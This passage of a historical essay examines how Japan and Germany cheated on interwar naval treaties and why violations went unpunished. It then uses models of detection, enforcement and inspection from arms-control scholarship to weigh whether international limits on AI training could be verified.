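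The remaining parties had prepared for this with an "escalator" clause in the 1936 treaty, which let members exceed the limits if an outsider did. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan whether it was building ships above those limits, and Japan declined to say. The three governments treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to act, and in June they raised their own battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. The arrangement was sensible because they could respond without proving what Japan was building. But they still underestimated the size of Japan's new battleships by nearly 20,000 tons.

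The delay probably did little harm. Jon Hoffman points out that once the limits ended, the Americans could have built ships as large as the *Yamato* but preferred battleships that fitted through the Panama Canal. Japan may even have hurt itself. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, it spent too much on the *Yamato* class and too little on intelligence and anti-submarine defence, which might have saved its merchant fleet.

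### Italy, Britain and the United States

Japan and Italy both had heavy cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit. In 1936 the *Gorizia*, one of Italy's overweight Zara class, put in at Gibraltar for repairs. British officers measured it there and concluded that it was well over the limit. Britain did not raise the matter publicly. By then it was worried about Germany and Japan and had little wish to start another quarrel with Italy. The episode fits Dodge and Hochberg's argument better than R Street's, because Britain found out about the violation and did nothing.

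Britain also exceeded the treaty limit. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton estimated that the cruiser *Kent* weighed around 10,600 tons, and he doubted that the Admiralty had ever told the government it was overweight. If he is right, the cabinet could have sincerely assured other powers that its cruisers complied with the treaty.

The American case depends more on interpretation. The Washington Treaty limited aircraft carriers to 27,000 tons but, as the text on ibiblio shows, let each power build two of up to 33,000. The United States used this exception to convert two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which came to about 36,000 tons each. It justified the difference by another clause, which allowed up to 3,000 extra tons when a navy rebuilt an existing ship to protect it against aircraft and submarines. It is questionable whether that clause covered a ship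 still under construction, and Jon Hoffman counts the two carriers as 3,000 tons over.

Each American carrier exceeded its limit by more tons than a Mogami exceeded its declared weight, but by a much smaller percentage, about 9%. More importantly, the United States claimed its allowance openly, so other governments could object, while Japan gave them false numbers. Britain protested about another American practice, the extensive modernisation of old battleships.

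### Did the treaties favour Japan?

R Street claims that the Washington Treaty reorganised naval competition "in a way that favored the party willing to defect". That is true only if the limits held the United States and Britain below what they would otherwise have built, and held Japan back less.

The United States built less than the naval treaties allowed, so the treaty limits were not what held it back. According to Jon Hoffman, Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines from 1923 to 1932, which was less than the treaties allowed. President Hoover requested no new ships. In 1936 the United States was more than 50,000 tons under its carrier limit, while Japan had built up to its own.

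Franklin Roosevelt began to change this in 1933. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 authorised more than a hundred ships over eight years, but only up to treaty strength. Michael Krepon, an arms control scholar, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that American plans in 1936 did not aim to reach even that level until 1942. The newspaper report in Papers Past shows that the act still governed new construction in March 1938, more than a year after the treaties behind it had expired. This is the best evidence for R Street's position, because American law still imposed a limit that Japan had escaped. But according to the same report, American cruisers had not yet reached the old limit, so the act was not the obstacle, at least for cruisers.

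Costlow replies that the treaties caused the reluctance to build. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that might be scrapped under the next agreement, and the British Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. But Krepon quotes Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty for the United States, as saying that it "was not the treaty, but Congress and the President" who prevented construction, with public support.

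Stimson was defending his own work, but the order of events supports him. Congress had rejected President Wilson's larger building programme and cut the navy's personnel before the Washington conference met. Costlow's argument is also hard to reconcile with his own view that treaties mostly ratify earlier decisions. If the Americans had already decided not to build, the treaty can't have been the main thing stopping them. It probably made an existing reluctance easier to defend, and for somewhat longer than was wise.

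The ships that the Washington Treaty left unlimited provide a rough test of whether limits restrained Japan. Japan did best in these classes. By 1927, according to Jon Hoffman's figures, it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States, and 72 postwar destroyers, compared with 12. The London treaty then capped these classes, and Japanese construction slowed. This suggests that limits restrained Japan more than the United States, which was building little. The test is imperfect because the halt on battleships gave Japan a reason to put its effort into cruisers. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry and was vulnerable because it did not cover every region and type of ship.

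What Japan would have built without a treaty depends largely on what one assumes about Congress. Naval Gazing (2018) argues that Japan received far more tonnage than its economy could have won in an open race. Japan's naval leaders thought so too. During the Washington talks, they advised their delegate that the empire "cannot compete with the United States numerically" (quoted in Costlow). Jon Hoffman calculates that without an agreement in 1922, Japan would have had 55% of American strength in battleships, slightly less than the 60% it received. But that assumes the Americans would have finished and kept their fleet. If Congress had stopped paying, which seems quite possible, Japan could have passed 60%.

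Japan did gain from one provision of the treaty, which barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam. That gain did not depend on cheating or withdrawal. Krepon cites the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that the ban gave Japan unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. Samuel Eliot Morison, the American navy's wartime historian, blamed the treaties for leaving both places defenceless. Jon Hoffman replies that the United States was free to fortify Hawaii and spent almost nothing on it. That weakens Morison's complaint, but a government that has neglected its bases may still want to fortify them when war threatens, and the treaty prevented the United States from doing so in the Philippines and Guam until 1937.

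The case for premise 3, that the honest party loses ground it cannot easily win back, is strongest for the last years before the war. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, write that Roosevelt at first responded to Japan's departure with restraint, hoping to draw it back into talks. Japanese admirals had concluded that American industry would not matter if American politicians refused to use it. They were wrong. By 1939 the United States had more ships under construction than Japan, and it then ordered a fleet that Japan could not hope to match. (Costlow makes a similar argument, but relies heavily on John H. Maurer's earlier work, so the two are not really independent.)

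The United States therefore caught up, but only after Japan had used its lead. A Japanese government paper of September 1941 warned that American naval power would overtake Japan's "after next autumn" and argued for attacking soon. Japan had announced its withdrawal from the naval treaty almost seven years earlier. A longer notice period would have helped only if Congress had used the time to build ships.

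## Captured documents and the German case

The Allies captured most of Germany's important naval archives in 1945. At Nuremberg, prosecutors used some of them against Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy from 1928 to 1943. Japan's shipyard figures show only what its ships weighed, but the German papers also record what officers wanted to hide, from whom, and what they planned to answer if anyone asked.

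Japan had negotiated its naval limits, but Germany spent most of this period evading limits that the victors had imposed after a war. Germany did not negotiate limits of its own until June 1935, so its earlier evasions are weaker evidence of how a state treats an agreement it has chosen to sign.

The navy's own account of the first period is Schuessler's *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937), which the naval high command printed in secret. The copy at Nuremberg is number 274. Schuessler was apparently the officer who had run the navy's budget department, including the secret accounts, until 1934. Raeder told his interrogators that he thought Schuessler had worked from official files, according to the transcript in the Mazal Library.

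Schuessler wrote to celebrate the officers who had defied the treaty, so he had reason to exaggerate. Raeder was on trial for planning aggressive war and wanted every violation to look small. Their accounts are fairly reliable where they agree, as they do about the submarine work abroad.

### Secret money

In early 1923 the navy gave Captain Walter Lohmann, head of its transport division, full charge of its "black" funds. *The Lohmann Affair*, an article on the CIA's website, puts the original sum at $25 million or more. The money, which helped to pay for rearmament, came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap.

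This work included "sports" clubs, a disguised naval office abroad, and efforts to interest the film industry in naval recruitment, according to the navy's outline for a later official history. Prosecutors read the outline out at Nuremberg, and the French history site PHDN reproduces it. In 1927 the Phoebus film company, which Lohmann had backed with navy money, went bankrupt, and the proceedings exposed the secret fund. Lohmann lost his post over the affair in January 1928, the navy's commander lost his that September, and Otto Gessler resigned as defence minister.

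The title of Schuessler's chapter on these years, as PHDN gives it, refers to arming "behind the back of the Reich Government and of the legislative body". For four years the navy had deceived German ministers as well as the Allies. A German bankruptcy case, not foreign inspectors, then revealed the deception. The exposure changed control of the money more than its purpose. In the summer of 1928, Gessler's successor, Wilhelm Groener, dissolved Severa, a front company that stored naval aircraft and employed former naval pilots, but that autumn he set up another with similar tasks. According to Schuessler, Hitler's government later dispensed with the body that had checked secret spending and greatly enlarged the special budget, partly with credits for job creation.

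Germany was a democracy until 1933, with elections, courts and a fairly free press, yet its navy violated the Treaty of Versailles during those years. Those institutions made the cheating harder to keep secret but did not make the navy obey. This counts against Dodge and Hochberg, who cite Germany under Versailles as a state that could cheat because no rule of law held it to its treaties.

### Submarines designed in The Hague

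The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having submarines, so the navy maintained its design expertise through a Dutch company. Three German shipyards founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, "engineering office for shipbuilding") in July 1922, and the navy funded it. The firm moved from Kiel to The Hague in 1925. It sold submarine designs to foreign navies, and the boats built from them served as prototypes for the ones Germany wanted.

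A yard in Turku built three medium-sized submarines for Finland to IvS designs and then, in 1931, laid down a small coastal one, the *Vesikko*. It was 40.9 metres long and displaced 254 tonnes on the surface, the same as Germany's first new submarines, the Type IIA boats of 1935. The larger Finnish boats were forerunners of the Type VII, which Germany later built in greater numbers than any other type. A yard in Cádiz, Spain, built a boat that Turkey bought in 1935 and that served as the prototype for another German class. The navy's outline describes the work in Spain as its own first U-boat construction since the war. It also mentions training crews in Spain and Finland, and a U-boat school, founded in 1932, that the navy disguised as an anti-submarine warfare school.

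Some of this may have been stretching the rules rather than breaking them. Raeder's lawyer argued that Versailles banned only building and buying submarines, so making parts for them was lawful. The navy seems to have had little faith in that argument. In September 1933 it drew up a list of thirty violations, with suggested excuses, for Germany's representative at the League of Nations Disarmament Conference. One excuse in the official trial record, available online from Project Gutenberg, reads "Difficult to detect. If necessary can be denied." Asked about this excuse in court, Raeder gave submarine parts as his example.

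He said that the parts were made in 1934 and 1935 and the first submarine was launched at the end of June 1935. Britain had signed the agreement that made it legal less than two weeks earlier. An inspector who counted finished submarines in May 1935 would have correctly reported none, although Germany already had a tested design, trained men and the components for several boats. A ban on possessing a weapon gives little warning if it leaves a state free to prepare everything short of final assembly.

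### What the inspectors knew

Versailles, unlike the BWC, gave the other parties inspectors on the ground. Gordon (2018) reports in *Long-Term Deception*, a study mainly of the German air force, that the Inter-Allied Control Commission carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924. Many sites had advance warning, and the inspectors also chased false rumours, including one about baby carriages that could be reassembled as machine guns. They had to work through a German liaison office, which obstructed them at every opportunity. German officials had been shocked that the Allies allowed such an office.

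Paperwork was not much help either. Raeder testified, according to the records of the Nuremberg Trials Project, that the navy gave old guns to the army for scrapping and got receipts for them. The army scrapped ten and kept the others for fortifications.

The inspectors were not really fooled. Raeder recalled that when the naval control officers left Kiel in 1925, a British commander told his German counterpart, "You did not say a single word of truth." The commander then thanked him for lying skilfully enough to let them accept it. Raeder told this story to show that the violations were trivial, so he may have embellished it. But it fits the final report of the commission, which the Allies withdrew in January 1927. The report concluded that Germany had never intended to disarm and had done everything it could to frustrate the inspections. Gordon says that London and Paris apparently ignored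 the report because it contained no "smoking gun".

### Why the violations went unpunished

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the political will to act. They cite Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his disarmament work, though they dismiss his wider views as nonsense. They are largely right about Versailles, although "will" covers several different problems.

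Few of the violations were serious enough to justify a crisis. The German navy's list of thirty violations included 43,000 gas masks where the treaty allowed 22,500, and guns on two small vessels that protected fishing boats. A government that threatened force over items like these would have looked ridiculous, even if together they suggested a plan.

Another was that Britain no longer believed in the limits. Its delegates at the Disarmament Conference had repeatedly said that they favoured gradually restoring Germany's equal rights, which made it hard for Britain to punish Germany for exceeding the limits early. Raeder told the court that the navy had been preparing for the limits to be relaxed.

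Berlin expected some reaction. When Hitler left the League of Nations in October 1933, the defence minister ordered plans for resisting sanctions, but Raeder remembered that things stayed "absolutely quiet". Each unanswered violation presumably made the next easier to approve.

By the spring of 1935, newspapers were reporting on Germany's secret U-boat plans. Airminded's *Light and sound*, a historian's summary of a 1999 article by Joseph Maiolo, quotes reports from April and May. The naval correspondent of the *Daily Telegraph* wrote about German experiments in mass production. In June, Britain signed an agreement that permitted the U-boats.

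Still, detection and political will are harder to separate than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. If German leaders had been certain that nobody would act, they would have had less reason to hide. Raeder said that Hitler was anxious to keep the submarine parts from complicating the talks with Britain, which was "peculiarly sensitive" on the subject. He added that the navy wanted to avoid quarrels with politicians at home, though that applied mainly before 1933. Exposure at the wrong moment might therefore have harmed Germany. A final report without conclusive proof also gave London and Paris an excuse to do what they already preferred.

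### False tonnages

The Deutschland class, Germany's three "pocket battleships", is the simplest case of a false weight. Versailles limited each ship to 10,000 tons. At Nuremberg, more than a decade after Versailles had ceased to bind the navy, the defence submitted a German vice admiral's affidavit that still gave the ships' total as 30,000 tons. Raeder noticed the mistake, and his lawyer corrected the figure to about 34,000, as the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* shows. On the corrected figure, the ships averaged 13% over the limit, though the *Deutschland* itself, usually put at about 10,600 tons, was only about 6% over.

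The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as further ships of this type. In June 1934 Hitler approved enlarging them to 18,000 or 19,000 tons, nearly double the Versailles limit. The navy knew that a planned third turret would bring them to 25,000 or 26,000 tons. The 1935 agreement made ships of that size lawful. That November the German naval attaché in London declared them at 26,000 tons, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025).

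An internal navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 compares such declarations with the ships' real weights. It survives in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), and is the source of both sets of weights below, except those for the Deutschland class. The limits for the later ships come from an Anglo-German agreement of July 1937 and a protocol of June 1938, both of which Raeder's lawyer summarised in court.

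| Ships | Limit per ship (tons) | Declared | Real | Excess over declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland class, average of three | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 11,300 | 13% |
| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* | 35,000 from July 1937 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 35,000 from July 1937; 45,000 from June 1938 | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| H class, planned | As for *Bismarck* | 43,000 to 46,850 proposed | 56,200 | 20% to 31% |

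The *Scharnhorst* was never above the limit for a single battleship, and even the 31,800 tons given by MaritimeQuest would still be well below it. The breach was the false declaration. The *Bismarck*, besides being falsely declared, was over the limit, at least on paper, for about a year. The limit rose to 45,000 tons while the ship was still unfinished, and Germany could then have legally declared its true tonnage, but seems never to have done so.

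Raeder admitted the figures were false but denied this was deliberate. He said the navy had declared the original designs and then added bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink. Designers who had not built a battleship for many years misjudged how much the bulkheads would weigh. The extra draught was a nuisance because German river mouths are shallow.

This may explain how the ships became heavier, and something similar had happened to Japan's cruisers, but it does not explain the figures for the planned H class. Nobody had begun building those ships, so they could not have gained weight during construction, yet the memorandum lists three possible declared weights alongside a single real weight of 56,200 tons. The highest declared weight, 46,850 tons, is almost exactly the real weight divided by 1.2. The declared weights of the earlier ships were too low by nearly the same factor, so by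 1938 the navy may have been understating weights by a standard factor.

The 1937 agreement allowed a party to exceed the limit if another power did so or if its own security required it, provided that it gave notice. Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, cross-examining Raeder for Britain, asked why Germany had not just told London about the extra weight. Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." A possible reason appears in the memorandum, which advises against declaring more than Britain, Russia or Japan were likely to announce, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race. Raeder said correctly that this advice concerned future ships, but that does little for his defence.

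### Why the Admiralty believed the figures

The attaché gave the *Scharnhorst*'s length and beam as 226 and 30 metres. Both match the navy's internal figures, and both could be checked from a photograph. The navy falsified the weight and the draught, declaring a draught of 7.5 metres when the real one was 8.55.

The two false figures were also consistent with each other. A hull of that length and beam that sinks another 1.05 metres displaces roughly 5,000 more tons of water, assuming its outline at the waterline fills about 70% of a rectangle. This is close to the 5,300 tons the navy had concealed, so a British naval architect checking the declaration would have found nothing obviously wrong. Germany's rivers and the Baltic also provided an innocent explanation for a shallow draught. The *Scharnhorst* did not enter service until January 1939, so for most of the agreement's life there was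 no finished ship to observe.

The title of Maiolo's article on the Admiralty's technical intelligence about the German navy, *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996), suggests that somebody in Britain had doubts. Historians disagree about why such doubts changed so little. Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy* describes senior officials who fitted their picture of German power to the policies they already had. The naval agreement was one of those policies, and an official who had helped to make it had little reason to look for cheating.

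Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm for naval agreements with Hitler was much more rational than earlier studies had allowed. The terms of the 1935 agreement give this view some support. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the 35% ratio applied separately to each category of ship, apart from submarines, so Germany could not put its whole allowance into whichever type threatened Britain most. If Germany built up to the limits, it would have something like a smaller version of the Royal Navy, which the British knew how to fight.

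Evidence at Raeder's trial put Germany's battleship allowance at 183,750 tons. The four battleships and three pocket battleships really weighed 180,000 tons in total, so even the true fleet was within the allowance. Japan's false declarations had made room for a sixth cruiser, but Germany's made room for no ship that it finished. They did preserve a claim to future ships, because Germany declared only 152,000 tons and so appeared to have 31,750 tons left when it really had 3,750.

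If a lie of this size had been exposed, Britain would have had to either tolerate it or risk losing an agreement that still held Germany to about a third of British strength. But that argument works only if officials knew or strongly suspected what the ships weighed. Wark's explanation is probably better for officials who believed the declarations, and Maiolo's is probably better for the policy as a whole.

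Dodge and Hochberg's reading therefore fits only the first half of the German case. Under Versailles, the other powers knew enough to act but chose not to. Under the agreements of 1935 and 1937, which Germany had signed freely, the German navy misled Britain about the weight of its battleships. Better measurement could have helped there, although the case of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* suggests that it might not have changed British policy. Britain measured the *Gorizia*, found it overweight, and kept quiet.

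### What the cheating gained

Germany gained very little from the false tonnages. The extra steel made four battleships harder to sink, but only two of them were in service when war began in September 1939. Britain had fifteen battleships and battlecruisers, though its real margin was smaller than the difference in ship numbers. The British official history on ibiblio records that the Admiralty's war plans of January 1939 assumed a war against Germany and Italy together.

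The submarine work was more useful, but it did not produce a large force in time. Germany entered the war with 57 U-boats, many of them small coastal ones. In another part of the Nuremberg Trials Project record, Raeder testified that in 1938 the navy had still not built all the submarines that the 45% ratio allowed. He was answering Admiral Kurt Assmann, who had written that Germany did not keep to the 1935 agreement in the least. Both were partly right, because the navy stayed within its totals but lied about individual ships.

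The force was small partly because German naval leaders undervalued submarines, and British deception may have encouraged them to do so. Britain had developed ASDIC, an early form of sonar, and the Admiralty exaggerated what it could do. In 1936 a junior minister told the House of Commons that the navy had "an almost fool-proof" device against submarines. During the Spanish Civil War, British destroyers failed to sink an Italian submarine that had attacked them. The First Lord of the Admiralty then told Parliament, falsely, that no submarine had been there. Maiolo concludes that German expectations of British defences matched the image the Admiralty had cultivated. German experts were sceptical of the boasts, so it is hard to say how much difference the deception made.

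The British also neglected the submarine threat. *Neither Navy Was Ready* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1981) says the Admiralty's greatest error was to concentrate on large warships and not begin substantially increasing its anti-submarine forces until 1939. This made a modest German submarine force more dangerous than its size suggested.

The designs and trained men from the years of evasion long outlasted any advantage in tonnage. German yards eventually completed about 700 Type VII submarines, which descended from the boats IvS had designed for Finland. Without that work, Germany would have had to start again in 1935 after seventeen years without building a submarine. In his preface, also in PHDN's transcript, Schuessler conceded that officers could lay foundations in secret, but that their plans came to much only once Hitler had put the money and power of the whole state behind them.

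## Theory of cheating, detection and punishment

The Soviet, German and Japanese governments all exceeded limits that bound them, but a remedy that stopped one might have done nothing about the others. A simple model of the would-be cheater helps to explain why. A state that only weighs costs and benefits will cheat when:

chance of escaping detection × gain > chance of detection × penalty

Equivalently, the state cheats whenever the chance of detection is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). The numbers in the table are invented and the units are arbitrary.

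| Invented case | Chance of detection | Gain | Penalty | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value weapon, no inspection | 10% | 10 | 50 | 9 | 5 | above 17% |
| Visible weapon, weak punishment | 90% | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | above 95% |
| Hard-to-hide activity, very large gain | 90% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 45 | above 95% |

All three states cheat. With the low-value weapon, the state cheats because detection is too unlikely. The penalty is already stiff, so doubling the chance of detection to 20% would deter the state, because the expected penalty of 10 would then exceed the expected gain of 8. With the visible weapon, the penalty is too small. Raising it from 1 to 3 would deter the state, while raising the chance of detection to 95% would fall just short. In the last case, the gain is too large. If it were 400, the same inspectors and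 the same penalty would deter the state.

The second and third rows are mathematically equivalent, since the gain is twenty times the penalty in both, but they differ in practice. The penalty in the second row is trivial, so tripling it is easy. The third row needs a penalty above 111, more than double the existing one, and the other parties may be unable or unwilling to impose one that severe. Premise 3 of the argument against AI limits, that the honest party loses ground it cannot easily win back, amounts to a claim that AI belongs in the third row.

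The formula overstates how well inspection deters cheating, because it assumes that a cheater loses its gain once the others find out. Germany kept its submarine designs regardless of what foreigners learned about them. If the cheater keeps the gain either way, it will cheat whenever the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. The state with the visible weapon then compares a gain of 20 with an expected penalty of 0.9, and even certain detection would not deter it.

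### Detecting a breach in time

An honest party also has to learn of a breach early enough to do something about it. The condition for a timely response is:

detection delay + response time < time the cheater needs to secure its lead

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret battleship takes 48 months to build, and that rivals notice it after 9 months and need 36 more to produce an answer. They finish three months before the battleship is ready. Now suppose that a secret AI project takes 8 months, and that rivals are certain to discover it after 6 but need 4 more to agree on a response and carry it out. They are two months late despite certain detection. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes the same point about AI training. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning".

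We can combine the two conditions by using the chance of timely detection in the first formula. If monitors have a 20% chance each year of noticing a secret project, they will notice a five-year project about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). But if the response takes two years, they must discover the project in its first three years, and the chance of that is 49%. The same monitors would have no chance of discovering a two-year project in time. A claim that some method would catch 90% of violations therefore means little until we know how long the violation takes.

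Late detection can still come in time if the cheater needs even longer to make its weapons usable against its rival. When Pasechnik defected, more than fourteen years after the BWC took effect, the Soviet Union still had no good way to deliver its germs to the United States.

### Why a known breach may go unpunished

Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate of his day put too much weight on detection. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it feared consequences that outweighed its gains from cheating. The next year, in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?", he asked whether those consequences would ever follow. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes the article at length and goes through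 its argument step by step.

Iklé wrote that a state planning a breach will ask whether it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction", and he thought it often could. World opinion is weak because memories are short. Economic and political sanctions may worry a cautious violator but not an adventurous one. The injured government may also drop the sanctions because some other long-term policy seems more important than a past breach.

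That leaves military measures, of which Iklé distinguished two kinds. First, a country can restore the position it would have had without the treaty by building what it had given up. This deters very little, because a cheater gains if it escapes notice and, if caught, is no worse off than if it had never signed. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Second, the country can try to leave the violator worse off than before. This would deter better, but it requires higher military spending and risks a faster arms race, which Iklé called a double sacrifice. A democratic government would have to persuade the public to accept both, using evidence that seemed authoritative and impartial.

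In the first formula, a 20% chance of detection was enough to deter the state with the low-value weapon. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will impose the penalty, the expected penalty falls from 10 to 5, and the state goes back to cheating.

Governments that discover a violation may even prefer to keep it quiet. Using declassified documents, Carnegie and Carson (2018) found in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that American leaders obscured some nuclear violations when they thought that the violator's progress was irreversible and that publicity would lead other states to break the rules too. Public discussion of a breach can also stall on the details. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator on the intelligence committee, complained in an article sent to President Reagan in 1983 that the debate over Soviet violations had become quibbling over "technical and legalistic trivia". He thought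 the real issue was the state of American forces after two decades of arms control.

The best reply to Iklé is that he wrote before most enforcement mechanisms existed. Roberts pointed out that the United States had since joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and that governments had learned more about when sanctions work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders to make a deal. This reply became considerably less convincing after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Roberts also conceded that there were few examples of restoring compliance without a change of regime.

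A better argument against Iklé's pessimism may be that states often punish a breach by copying it. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. They argue that fear of such retaliation restrains states more than a treaty's legal status does. The threat was not credible for biological weapons because, as Roberts notes, the United States was never going to respond to Soviet cheating by rebuilding an arsenal it had given up as useless. It would be more credible for AI, where the honest party could resume the training it had suspended. But resuming training is still Iklé's restorative measure, and it deters only a rival that fears an open race more than it values a head start.

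Each side's stakes also matter. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2018) applied Iklé's question to four cases, including Versailles and Iraq. Among other things, it examined whether the violator cared more about the outcome than the enforcers did. Germany clearly cared more than the powers enforcing Versailles.

### Inspection and military secrets

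States that fear secret cheating could in principle allow each other to inspect. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they seldom do because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying.

In this argument, an agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race, and either would lose its share of the saving if the agreement collapsed. For the agreement to hold, monitoring must be good enough that a cheater would probably be caught and lose its share before its weapons were ready. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit the weaknesses it had seen, than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, so no agreement is possible even if both would be better off with one.

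Coe and Vaynman put the first part in a formula. Leaving out a discount for time, which barely matters over short periods, a state will comply with an agreement that has no inspections if:

[s + d(1 − s)] × V ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that the other side's own intelligence detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, V is the most that compliance can be worth to the state, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. With invented values of V = 10, G = 60 and c = 1, d must be at least 44% to deter cheating if s is 10%, and at least 76% if s is 15%. So a fairly small increase in the speed of cheating can require much better monitoring.

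One of Coe and Vaynman's results bears directly on premise 3. They find that an agreement would always be possible if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing else of military use, even when the rival could arm quickly and the other side could respond only slowly. The honest party would lose nothing by signing, they reason, because without an agreement the rival would arm just as quickly and the response would be just as slow. Critics who point to the harm a cheater could do should therefore compare it with the harm the same rival could do with no agreement in place, but they rarely do. The result depends on instant detection, however. If the honest party holds back its own work for a year before it discovers the breach, it loses a year of work that it would have done without the agreement.

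Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman find similar worries about inspection between the world wars. Britain opposed arms inspections partly because they would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". American officials feared that inspectors would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were.

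Coe and Vaynman think that limits on large warships succeeded because spies and newspapers could check them without inspections. This is right about the number of ships but overstates how easily their weight could be checked. The Admiralty assured the cabinet in 1932 that a large excess "would be readily detected", but Germany later understated the weight of its battleships by thousands of tons each, and Britain did not challenge the figures.

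The trade-off can be changed, which is the best reply to the more pessimistic reading of their theory. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections of its own plants. The 1987 treaty used a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. States can also use a neutral inspector, though the Iraqi case shows why a suspicious government might not believe the inspector is neutral.

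Daley hopes that AI chips might produce a comparable proof, showing how an operator used them without exposing details of the training. But he warns that better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's data centres are. The inspected state would then want to report less. That would leave more doubt about compliance and strengthen those demanding more access.

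### Technology that is hard to tell apart

Jane Vaynman's later paper with Tristan Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examines why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Vaynman and Volpe note that almost every military technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements fail. They therefore ask whether an outsider can tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the two versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

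| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies in this way. They found almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception was the BWC, which they count in favour of their theory because verification problems left the treaty badly flawed. That is reasonable, but a theory that treats both a missing treaty and a signed one as support is hard to refute. The best-prospects box contains only long-range rockets and early satellites.

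The rocket case is more persuasive because it follows one technology as it changes. In 1964 the two superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as missiles, so the Americans wanted inspections, which Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because missiles were in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart, and talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

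Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike, and that inspectors would need access to code that also serves many other purposes. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. Such limits fail the timing condition for any danger that a country could not tolerate even once.

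Coe and Vaynman's forecast does not settle whether limits on compute would work. They excluded components such as microprocessors from the technologies they studied, so chips are not among the cases behind it. More importantly, inspectors need to tell military from civilian use only if the agreement treats the two differently, and a cap on all large training runs would apply to a chatbot and a weapons system alike. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the powers of the 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been far easier to check than a ban on military ones but would obviously have harmed civilian life. An AI cap would do similar harm, and inspections could still expose the commercial and military secrets held in data centres.

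### Whether enemies can agree at all

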